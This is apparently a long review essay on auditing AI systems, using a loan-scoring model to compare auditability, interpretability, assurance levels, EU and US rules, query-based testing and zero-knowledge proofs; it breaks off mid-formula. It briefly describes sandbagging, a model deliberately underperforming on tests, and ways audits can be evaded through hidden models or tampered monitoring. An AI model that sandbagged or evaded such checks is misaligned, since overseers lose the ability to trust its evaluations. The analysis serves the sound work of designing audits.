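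Records can also show where a result came from. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) treats auditability as one of four groups of technologies that can support trust, alongside fairness, explainability and safety. Auditability there depends on provenance, a traceable history that lets outsiders challenge an outcome. Suppose the lender had recorded the wrong area for the applicant, and the postcode index should have been 0, which gives a score of 1 and an approval. Rerunning the March model would not expose the mistake, because the model calculated the score correctly from the wrong index. Someone would have to trace the index back to the applicant's address.

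### Being auditable and passing an audit

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI defined auditability broadly in its 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Verma and colleagues quote, as something that "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes". Because this includes design processes, an examiner would want to know why the lender chose to use postcodes, which no log of decisions would show. The group placed auditability under accountability and explanations under transparency.

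*The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) pairs interpretability, auditability and explainability with a question each. For interpretability the question is "How does the AI model behave?", for auditability it is "Does the AI model behave as expected?", and for explainability it is how the model makes every decision. According to the paper, an auditable model lets auditors answer questions such as whether it contains bugs or unintentional biases, or whether it complies with a particular data protection law. The paper ranks explainability as the most demanding of the three because it lets people examine every part of the model.

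The phrase "behaves as expected" confuses being auditable with passing an audit. A company can keep perfect accounts that show it is bankrupt. Similarly, the original loan model is easy to audit against a rule that the postcode must never change a decision, even though it fails the audit. A better test is whether questions about the system can be answered, which it can pass even if the answer to "Are there any bugs?" is yes. Many of the answers have to come from people, though, because inspecting a model can't establish, for example, whether the company collected its data lawfully.

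Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of a system to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against predefined standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". They combine reviewability with a disclosure-based definition from Li and Goel (2024), which is worded almost identically to the one in the FAT/ML principles. Their combined definition usefully includes both the independent evaluator and the standard. But they also say that explainability helps an audit and opacity hinders it, so it is still debatable whether a system can be auditable without being interpretable.

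### The model, the system or the company

These writers also disagree about what can be auditable. For Benchekroun and colleagues, it is the model. Baeza-Yates and Matthews hold organisations responsible for entire systems as deployed, and Verma and colleagues include the processes for developing, testing and maintaining a system. Brundage and colleagues go furthest, arguing that audits of the most capable AI should focus mainly on the company as a whole.

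Their reason is the risk of what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but wrongly takes it to represent the whole. One cause is that developers run many models at once, and the auditor may see only the one with the fewest problems. The lender might use a second model for existing customers without anyone telling the auditor.

Settings around a model can change too, even if its weights do not. If the lender raised its threshold from 0 to 1.5, an applicant with a score of 1 would go from approval to refusal. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a relaxed filter or access to a new tool.

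Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A lender whose scoring model ignores postcodes can still discriminate by area if it advertises its loans only in certain districts. A company may also protect its public product well but its stored weights badly. A thief could then run the stolen model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, though they admit this is hard. This approach is convincing for a company with dozens of general-purpose models that change every week, but excessive for some narrower questions. To find out whether a postcode can change the lender's decisions, an examiner needs the formula, the threshold and proof that the lender uses them, but does not need to assess the lender's safety culture. How much of an organisation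 must be auditable depends on the claim someone wants to check.

### Making things auditable

In a 1996 article that Verma and colleagues quote, the accounting scholar Michael Power described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". People negotiate what will count as legitimate knowledge, and they reshape the organisation to supply it. Power was writing about auditing in general, and he rejected the idea, which the definitions so far can suggest, that a system either is or isn't auditable before the auditor arrives.

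For example, nobody can directly inspect whether a lender "treats applicants fairly". A regulator and the lender might agree to use approval rates by district as evidence, and to treat a gap of five percentage points as too large. The lender then sets up a monthly report and appoints someone to sign it. These steps make the lender's fairness auditable without changing its model.

Power's argument is encouraging for people who oversee opaque systems, because they can build evidence around a network without understanding it. But that evidence can also mislead them. The lender could reduce the gap between districts by discouraging some people from applying, and the monthly report would look better while the treatment of applicants got worse. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that audits of AI companies can easily cover what is most legible and miss what is most risky.

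Verma and colleagues also cite Brian Pentland, who wrote in 1993 that auditing turns something untrustworthy into a form that "auditors and the public can be comfortable with". People can feel this comfort even when an audit has checked very little, so comfort alone doesn't show that their trust is justified.

Much of the work of making a system auditable has to happen before the audit, because an auditor can't obtain a log that nobody kept. According to Verma and colleagues, developers often see documentation as time-consuming and optional, especially when they work on several projects at once. In healthcare, by contrast, regulators specify the required documentation more clearly and enforce it more strictly.

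### Evaluation, verification and audit

Writers use "audit" for work ranging from an afternoon of test queries to years of inspection. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, describe assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related practices. Brundage and colleagues distinguish these practices more sharply.

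In their terms, *verification* means checking whether a specific claim is true. If the lender says it stopped using postcodes in June, an examiner verifies this by inspecting the weights and the date the new model went into use. *Evaluation* means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The examiner might measure how often a change of postcode alone changes the decision, even if the lender has made no claim about it. *Assessment* covers both.

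Their general definition of an audit resembles ISO's but explicitly includes checking whether a company's stated information is accurate. Under their definition, a frontier AI audit must verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

These distinctions are useful when a company announces that outsiders have tested its model. A benchmark score is an evaluation, but it isn't an audit until someone says what score the standard requires and what the result implies about the company's claims. The score may also measure the wrong thing. CDT notes that it is still very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

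### Four levels of assurance

Even a proper audit can't check everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, not the company's performance, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The feasibility estimates below date from January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose and highly uncertain.

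| Level | Duration and cost | Access to the system | What the auditor takes on faith | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box, with several model versions and the option to switch off some safeguards | The company's statements about its practices, training and other systems | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer; $1 million or more | Grey-box, with samples of logs and training data | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Expected by mid-2026 |
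| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access, including inspection of hardware | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

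At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, reads documents the company provides and interviews key staff about its structure. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor might miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, and couldn't detect a model the company hid. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit, but they consider it better than self-assessment and the most that AI auditors had achieved when the paper was written.

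An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests, compares written policy with what staff say happens, and confirms that the model being audited is the one customers use. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. These checks should catch sloppiness and selective reporting, but they may miss fraud, because a company that knows how auditors choose their samples could hide a problem outside those samples.

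An AAL-3 audit covers everything the company does. It depends on compute accounting, a systematic record of how the company uses its computing power. If the record is complete, the company can't hide a large training run, because the auditors would notice the missing computation. The auditors watch major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company must pay them. But Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring equipment.

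AAL-4 is meant for that sceptic and borrows from how arms control treaties are verified. Several teams with no shared dependencies make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need this much certainty to cooperate on AI safety standards.

The two highest levels aren't feasible because much of the evidence they require doesn't exist yet. Someone first has to build reliable compute accounting and logs that reveal tampering, which is a technical example of Power's point. The dates in the table also assume that significant investment starts soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models,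 such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical limits well but also stand to benefit from more auditing.

An examiner may have to take even a simple model on trust. The loan model's three weights can be read in seconds, but unless the lender provides evidence from the live system, the examiner has to take the lender's word that these are the weights in use.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to expire automatically when one of its stated assumptions no longer holds. They suggest that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated tools to monitor the system's behaviour continuously. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors already do.

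### What current law asks for

The European Union's AI Act is partly about keeping systems auditable. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so they would cover the lender. Four of its articles set different requirements for the benefit of different people.

Article 11 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation has to show the authorities that the system complies with the Act. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These two articles come close to the ACM's idea of auditability and to reviewability. They would help an examiner reconstruct the March decision, and they apply equally to a formula with three weights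 and a network with billions.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions and make the system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A loan officer, for example, would need to know what a score of −1 means and when not to rely on it. This is closer to interpretation in Broniatowski's sense, understanding what an output means in context, than to understanding the model's calculations. Verma and colleagues, citing Pavlidis, point out that the Act gives no specific techniques or enforcement mechanisms for achieving explainability in audits.

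Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to have the deployer explain the system's role in it and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most listed high-risk systems. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The refused applicant could learn, for example, that the lender relied on an automated score and that the postcode lowered it. The article doesn't entitle the applicant to the weights, or to the records that an examiner would use to check the explanation.

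The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. For uses such as credit scoring, all four articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, which would then apply to these uses by 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender therefore has to check the amended timetable to know when it must comply with Articles 11 to 13.

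The Act doesn't usually require an outside audit. Verma and colleagues describe how "notified bodies", independent organisations that EU member states designate, examine the documentation and procedures of some high-risk systems. For most of the listed uses, however, including credit scoring, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. The lender must keep records that would allow an independent check, but it can start using the system before anyone independent has looked at them.

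Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The lender's small model is far outside the law's scope. Brundage and colleagues forecast that AAL-3 audits could be possible by 2028, but a legal duty to hire an independent auditor doesn't by itself determine how much the auditor will have to accept without checking.

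At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no enforcement mechanism. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, the accord leaves open the possibility of writing its measures into law later.

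The accord originally had no deadlines, and the government's AI task force agreed the first ones with the companies on 3 December. Each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up its own safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other dates. By the end of December, the companies must also announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

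None of these deadlines covers what the auditors may see, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If the companies pay the auditors they hire, the arrangement would also fall short of AAL-3, however much access the companies gave. The order of the dates is awkward too, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have the internal standards that the auditor might check it against.

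## Are interpretability and auditability the same thing?

People often use "interpretable", "auditable" and "explainable" as synonyms, as Benchekroun and colleagues note, and even their own definitions treat the three as levels of understanding a model. Writers who have looked at the relation more closely give four answers: interpreting and auditing are in effect one activity; interpretability is part of auditability; interpretability is an optional tool for auditors; or a system can be auditable even if nobody understands it at all.

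### Four answers

TechTarget's *How to ensure interpretability in machine learning models*, a trade-press guide, nearly treats interpretability and auditability as one activity. It defines auditability as reconstructing the exact path by which a model reached a decision, and interpretability as understanding the model's general strategy, so an audit becomes a stricter kind of interpretation. In the guide's example, a system that charges drivers with running red lights has to justify each charge by producing the number plate, the time the car entered the junction and the time the light changed. But this example is about records, since a log could hold all of that even if nobody knew how the network reads number plates.

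Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a much better case in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Test scores can't separate a model that reasons soundly from one that reaches the same answers by a brittle shortcut, but an account of their mechanisms could, and such an account would itself be an evaluation. Lee and colleagues require the account to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong, and reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism turns up on repeated runs and when the inputs shift. It must also predict what the model will do on untried inputs.

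The running example is a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it must give the doctor a grammatical gender and chooses the masculine. Suppose researchers find a neuron that produces this choice, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the system infers gender from profession, or it might detect men. Both explanations fit all the training data, so telling them apart requires a sentence where they differ, such as one about a male teacher.

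The argument depends on having interpretability methods that work, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these are still far off. They grade four families of methods against the three conditions, and none meets all three. Attention maps, which show how a model's attention mechanism weights different parts of the input, meet none. Lee and colleagues also call interpretation and evaluation "complementary tools", which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

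Li and Goel (2024) take the ingredient view in *Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI*, a review of the research on AI audits. They list explainability and understandability among the things that enhance auditability, along with traceability, accessibility, reproducibility and transparency, in a passage that Verma and colleagues quote. Their companion case study, *Operationalizing AI Auditability Measures* (2024), adds that developers must build in such measures at various stages of a system's life. Saying that explainability "enhances" auditability leaves open whether an audit can succeed without it.

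*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) measures how useful explanations are to an auditor. The auditor sends inputs to whoever holds the model and gets back decisions, with or without explanations, and the paper compares how many inputs the auditor needs in each case. The baseline auditor uses no explanations and still reaches a verdict, so explanations can't be essential to every audit.

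Verma and colleagues go furthest in separating the two. Their definition of auditability doesn't depend on explainability, and they say that auditability makes formal oversight possible where explainability is lacking. They still consider explainability a great help to auditors, but that doesn't make it necessary. The real conflict is over whether an audit requires understanding.

### Four cases

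If interpretability and auditability were the same, no system could have one without the other. The lender's possible systems include both mixed cases:

| | Auditable | Not auditable |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | The three-weight loan model, if the lender gives an examiner the weights, dated records and evidence of which version is in use | The same model, if the lender keeps the formula secret and keeps no records |
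| Not interpretable | A large network with open query access, full logs and a fixed version, for questions about approval rates | A large network rented from a supplier that changes it without notice, blocks test applications and keeps no logs |

An examiner can fully understand a model and still be unable to audit it. The secret loan model arguably isn't interpretable to the examiner, who has never seen it. But if the lender handed over today's weights, the examiner would understand the formula as well as anyone can and still couldn't settle the applicant's complaint without records from March.

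Conversely, an examiner can audit a lender's network without learning how it works. Suppose the rule is that approval rates in two districts may not differ by more than five percentage points. The examiner draws 5,000 logged applications at random from each district and reruns them on the fixed version of the network to check that the log is accurate. The network approves 62% in one district and 54% in the other. The gap is eight points, with a 95% margin of error of about two points either way, so the lender has broken the rule.

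The qualification "for questions about approval rates" in the table is important, because the same examiner with the same access might be unable to tell the applicant *why* the network refused them. A system is auditable for a particular claim, just as a model is interpretable to a particular person. It would be useful to know in advance which claims can't be checked with queries alone.

### What queries can settle

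Yadav and colleagues supply a definition that does this. Let *h* be a model, and let *s(h)* be a score from 0 to 1 for how far the model has some property, with 0 meaning not at all. The property is *testable* on a set of inputs *X* if, for any two models *h₁* and *h₂* that the auditor is considering:

if *h₁(x)* = *h₂(x)* for every *x* in *X*, then *s(h₁)* = *s(h₂)*.

Models that agree on every input must also agree on the property. Otherwise, the auditor could not find out which model was answering, however many questions they asked.

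An examiner can test a model's approval rate for a group of applicants by querying the model. The rate is the number of approvals divided by the number of applicants, so two models that make the same decision about each applicant have the same rate. The examiner needs to know who the applicants are, though, and querying the model won't reveal that.

The regulator can also test whether the postcode can change a decision, a property Yadav and colleagues call feature sensitivity. Its paired applications differ only in postcode, so it needs only the model's outputs to check whether any pair gets two different decisions. If the decisions differ in 1% of all pairs, 300 pairs chosen at random will include at least one such pair with a probability of about 95%.

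Whether the model *uses* a redundant input is a different question. Suppose the lender's form also has a branch index, which always equals the postcode index because each area has its own branch, and the system rejects any form where the two differ. One model gives the postcode a weight of 2 and the branch a weight of 0, and another does the reverse. Both models give the same output for every form that anyone can submit, but only the first uses the postcode.

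The difference matters even though both models give every applicant the same decision. A rule against feeding postcodes into the model would forbid only one of them, and their decisions would start to differ if the lender redrew its branch areas. An examiner who can read the weights will see the difference at once. So would an examiner who could use test forms with mismatched indices, because testability depends on which inputs *X* contains.

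Queries can check some claims about the reason for a decision, but others require looking inside the model. "You would have got the loan with an average postcode" is a claim about what the model outputs for a different input, so queries can check it. But suppose one model turns each postcode into an estimate of how often people there default, and another turns it into a guess at the applicant's ethnicity. If both happen to subtract the same number of points for every postcode, their outputs never differ. Only the second model refused the applicant for a reason related to ethnicity, and no set of queries can establish which model was used. Lee and colleagues worry about this situation, in which the examiner has to look inside the model.

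Interpretability can't answer every audit question that queries leave open. Yadav and colleagues point out that audits of privacy and data deletion concern the learning algorithm rather than the finished model, so their methods don't apply. The examiner needs records of the training process, because even a perfect understanding of the weights wouldn't help if a lawful and an unlawful process could have produced the same weights.

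A testable claim can also take a lot of work to check. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that an auditor who knows nothing about a model beyond its test results must try every input in a finite set to be certain that the model never misbehaves on that set, since any untried input could be a bad one. Testing only a sample can be risky when failures are rare. If ten inputs out of a million are bad, an auditor who tries 100,000 at random has about a 35% chance of missing all ten.

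More common faults are much easier to find. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models of stroke outcomes. An AI auditor that had access only to the models' predictions found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, though a script they wrote for the purpose found all 24.

All of this assumes that the answers come from the right model. Yadav and colleagues concede that the auditor cannot detect it if the lender answers using a different model. They suggest handing the model to a trusted third party, although cryptography can do part of that job without a third party.

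### Proof without disclosure

In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that people can hold a decision system to account even when it is secret. They doubt that publishing the source code would make it accountable. The code of a machine learning system shows how the system learns, not the rule it has learned. Publication can also help tax cheats avoid an audit, and a person who has read the published rule can still wonder whether anyone applied it to their case.

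They first want *procedural regularity*, which means that the same rule decides every case and that the decision-maker fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect. They combine two cryptographic tools to prove this. A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. The lender computes a short string from a file and publishes it. The string reveals nothing about the file, and the lender can't later produce a different file that matches it. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the textbook example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without either disclosing how much they have.

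The lender could use them like this:

1. In February, it publishes a commitment to its scoring rule.
2. When it refuses the applicant in March, it publishes a commitment to the application and another to the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed application, gives the committed decision.
4. If the applicant complains in September, a court can order the lender to open the commitments.

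The June retraining is no longer a problem, because the lender can't pass off the new weights as the old ones. The method can also prove some properties of the rule. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed, which only requires running the rule twice. Our lender couldn't prove the same about this applicant's postcode, because an average postcode would have changed the decision.

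Their main case study is the American diversity visa lottery, which awards up to 50,000 visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials rig it, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who take a visa as evidence that they secretly work for the United States. Publishing everything would expose the applicants' identities and still would not prove that the draw was fair, because the software generates new random numbers on each run, so nobody can repeat the draw.

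Kroll and colleagues propose that outside organisations or the applicants supply the random starting value. The State Department would commit to its software and the list of entries, then prove that the two produce the announced winners. Kroll and colleagues admit that it is harder to prove that the list contains only real applicants.

A proof of this kind shows that someone followed a rule, but the rule may be a bad one. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the justification of a rule as a separate problem. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code, so constraints on the decision procedure can't guarantee a result free of discrimination. If past lending left one district poorer, a lender can apply the same income rule to everyone and still refuse most of the people who live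 there.

### What current proofs cover

Proofs about real models have become practical when the models are small. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) trained a loan model with four inputs, including income and loan amount, on American mortgage applications from 2022. They proved the size of the gap in approval rates between white and non-white applicants without revealing the model's weights. The proof covered 32,768 applications in 32 batches and took under four seconds per batch. The proven gap was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap in the held-out data. This is the approval-rate audit from the table, except that the examiner doesn't need query access.

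Proofs for large models still take a long time to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a seven-billion-parameter language model. A full proof of one run took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. Most such systems also prove the calculation for a whole-number approximation of the model, whose answers can differ from the ones customers receive.

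*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the imitation by letting the model run normally and then proving that a random sample of its calculations was done correctly. The customer can check that a reply came from the model and hidden instructions the provider committed to, without ever seeing those instructions. Because only a sample is proved, a provider using the default setting could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that common ways of cheating, such as swapping in a cheaper model for a whole reply, corrupt far more than half of the computation.

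Some checks need no secrecy and can use much simpler methods. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies auditors who can get help from a model owner they don't trust. Measuring an error rate to within a percentage point takes around 10,000 graded cases. In the simplest version of the paper's method, the owner grades all of them and the auditor regrades a random sample. If the owner's total is wrong by one percentage point, at least 100 of the 10,000 grades must be false, and 300 random checks will catch at least one of them with a probability of about 95%. The auditor still has to collect the 10,000 cases but only has to grade 300, which matters if each grade takes an expert's time.

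None of these methods requires anyone to understand the model. A zero-knowledge proof is an especially clear example of auditing without interpretability, because it shows the examiner that a claim about the model is true without revealing anything else about it.

But the claim is reliable only if its inputs are. Uddin and colleagues found that a placeholder code in the mortgage data had distorted the fairness figure, so they had to clean the data before they could use the figure. A proof computed on the uncleaned data could have been valid even though the figure was wrong. Their prototype also doesn't let the examiner check separately that the proved weights are the ones the bank uses. And a bank could remove applications that reflect badly on it before the examiner draws a sample, unless it has already committed to the whole pool. Uddin and colleagues designed that safeguard but haven't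 built it.

Cryptographic proofs can't cover the human parts of an audit. American bank supervisors expect an independent party to validate each model. Cryptography can prove that a validator's key signed the report, but Uddin and colleagues accept that it can't prove the validator read the report carefully or was competent to judge it. They regard validators signing without real scrutiny as arguably the most important way this kind of oversight fails in practice. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise presents such proofs only as evidence for auditors to use in a wider assessment.

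### Which answer fits which question

Verma and colleagues are right that a system nobody understands can still be audited for questions about its outputs, such as its approval rates or its sensitivity to a postcode. Explanations are an optional tool for answering these questions, as in *XAudit*. An auditor also doesn't need to understand the system to check whether the lender applied the rule it had committed to or obtained its training data lawfully, but the evidence has to come from proofs and records instead of queries.

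Interpretability is necessary, however, when an audit concerns the model's own reasons. To find out whether the network treated a postcode as a sign of ethnicity, somebody has to examine the mechanism, and the resulting interpretation is the audit's main evidence. Interpretation and auditing are closest here, but they still aren't identical. An engineer at the lender who traces the mechanism out of curiosity has interpreted the model, but an audit also requires someone independent, a standard to apply, and proof that this is the model in use. If Lee and colleagues are right about current methods, it may not yet be possible to audit a large network for such questions at all.

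Li and Goel's looser claim, that explainability enhances auditability, fits best when the examiner doesn't know what to look for. Lee and colleagues imagine researchers who have never heard of gender bias in translation but notice that a model's internal representations of gender and profession are entangled. That would give them a reason to write test sentences about female doctors, and ordinary queries could then show whether the translations were biased.

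## Do explanations make an audit easier, and who checks the explanations?

Li and Goel claim that explainability enhances auditability. *XAudit*, by Yadav and colleagues, measures how much explanations help an examiner determine whether a particular input can change a model's decision. With some kinds of explanation, the examiner needs one query instead of hundreds, while other kinds may not reduce the number at all. Any reduction depends on the explanations being true.

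### Auditing with honest explanations

In the *XAudit* protocol, the lender and the examiner agree on a type of explanation beforehand. In each round, the examiner chooses an application, and the lender returns a decision and an explanation. The examiner then either asks again or stops and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the postcode can change decisions. The examiner knows the general form of the model, such as a weighted sum, but not its parameters.

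Yadav and colleagues call two applications that differ only in postcode a responsive pair if they get different decisions. The score *s(h)* is the share of all such pairs that are responsive under model *h*. An examiner counts as an (ε, δ)-auditor if two conditions hold for every model the lender might have:

- if *s(h)* > ε, the examiner answers "yes" with a probability of at least 1 − δ;
- if *s(h)* = 0, the examiner always answers "no".

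ε is the largest share of responsive pairs that the examiner is willing to overlook, and δ is the accepted risk of missing a larger share. The definition gives no guarantee when the share is above zero but no higher than ε.

The random paired applications described earlier can meet this standard without any explanations. The examiner answers "yes" as soon as one pair is responsive. If a share ε of all pairs is responsive, one random pair fails to reveal it with a probability of 1 − ε, and *n* independent pairs all fail with a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ. The examiner needs

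(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means *n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives *n* ≥ 298.1, so the examiner needs 299 pairs, or 598 applications. For ε = 0.001 and the same δ, the examiner needs 2,995 pairs. The method works on any model and never flags one that ignores the postcode, because such a model has no responsive pairs.

For a linear model, one counterfactual explanation can replace all of these pairs. In *XAudit*, a counterfactual is the nearest application that would get the opposite decision, measured in a straight line with every input free to change. An applicant with an income of −1, a debt of 1 and a postcode index of −1.5 has a score of −2 − 1 − 3 = −6. The decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. The shortest path to it is at right angles, which for a weighted sum means changing each input in proportion to its weight. A change of *t* × (2,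 −1, 2) raises the score by *t* × (4 + 1 + 4) = 9*t*, so the score reaches zero when *t* = 6/9. The nearest boundary point is therefore (1.33, −0.67, 1.33) away, and the counterfactual lies just beyond it.

The last of the three numbers isn't zero, so the model uses the postcode. If the lender used the lookalike model with weights 4, −1 and 0, the same query would give (1.18, −0.29, 0), and the examiner would correctly answer "no". Yadav and colleagues prove that one truthful counterfactual is always enough to answer correctly for a linear model. Learning the weights from decisions alone takes more queries as the number of inputs grows.

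The lender may not like this efficiency, because the examiner now knows that the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1 to 2, which is most of what the lender wanted to keep secret. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest that cryptographic proofs might resolve it.

### Explanations that help less

An anchor explanation gives conditions that define a group of similar applications, nearly all of which get the same decision. For this applicant, it might be "Anyone with below-average income, above-average debt and a below-average postcode index is refused." This is true of both the loan model and the lookalike that ignores the postcode, so it doesn't help the examiner tell them apart.

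In the worst case, an anchor contains no new information. It might cover only applications in which every original input is scaled by the same factor. Doubling every input doubles the loan score without changing its sign, so the examiner could have predicted those decisions. Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor who receives anchors like these needs about as many queries as one who receives no explanations.

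For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. If the postcode appears on the path, the auditor concludes that it can affect the tree's decisions. If not, the auditor changes an input so that the next application takes a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The method assumes that every question can affect the decision, but a tree can contain a question about the postcode whose answers all lead to the same decision.

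These worst cases turn out to be pessimistic. Yadav and colleagues trained trees on three public datasets and ran their auditor 1,000 times on each tree. A selection of the results shows how much the savings vary:

| Data, input being audited and tree depth | Questions and end points in the tree | Average queries with decision paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, gender, 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
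| Land cover, wilderness area, 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Ordinary anchors also helped the auditor learn a linear model of the adult income data more accurately, using fewer than half as many queries as without them.

Yadav and colleagues also give a general recipe. The auditor keeps a list of every model that fits the answers so far, chooses the query that will shorten the list most, and stops when all the remaining models agree about the postcode. The auditor can often stop early, for example when every remaining model gives the postcode a positive weight, because the exact weight doesn't affect the verdict. But nobody could keep such a list for a large neural network, and the experiments cover only linear models and trees.

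### When the explanation may be false

Suppose the lender gives true decisions but can't be trusted about explanations. It tells the same applicant that they would have got the loan if their income had been a little over three units higher. This is accurate, since three units add six points. But it isn't the nearest counterfactual, which is at a distance of 2 rather than 3. An examiner who assumed it was the nearest would see no change in postcode and wrongly clear the lender.

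Yadav and colleagues propose that the examiner check a claimed counterfactual by testing random applications closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. If the lender approves any of them, the claim is false. With three inputs, about 7% of the applications within a distance of 3 lie across the boundary, so 39 random tests have a 95% chance of exposing a false claim. With 30 inputs and the same two distances, the share falls to about one in 90,000. Yadav and colleagues note that this check can be computationally hard for some kinds of model.

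Anchors also take a lot of work to check. To estimate what share of a box gets the claimed decision, the examiner can test random applications from inside it. By the bound that Yadav and colleagues use, estimating this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests for a single anchor. The examiner could have answered the original question about postcodes with 299 random pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who expects lies is better off without anchors.

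### Applicants who compare their letters

Applicants have less power than an examiner because they can't choose test applications and can only pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many people it would take to find out whether the explanations match the model.

One definition of a local explanation combines a region around the applicant with a simple rule that is supposed to describe the model's decisions there. The Anchors method fits this definition, with a box as the region and "always refused" as the rule. So does LIME, a popular method that approximates a complicated model near one input with a weighted sum. SHAP, another common method, doesn't fit because it has no clear region.

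The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives a different decision from the model. If 200 applicants fall in a region where the rule is "always refused", and the model approves 30 of them, the local loss is 15%. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, and the *explainability loss* is the share of all applicants whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. If γ is 10%, the explanation in this example is above the threshold.

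A provider can reduce the loss to zero by making each region so small that it contains only the applicant. The explanation would then be "people exactly like you are refused", which is useless. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore also measure *locality* (λ), the share of the population in the provider's smallest region.

Their main theorem is a lower bound. Let *t* be the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the final estimate. For any auditor and almost any population, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality λ for which

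*c₀* / (*t* × λ^(1 − *c₁t*))

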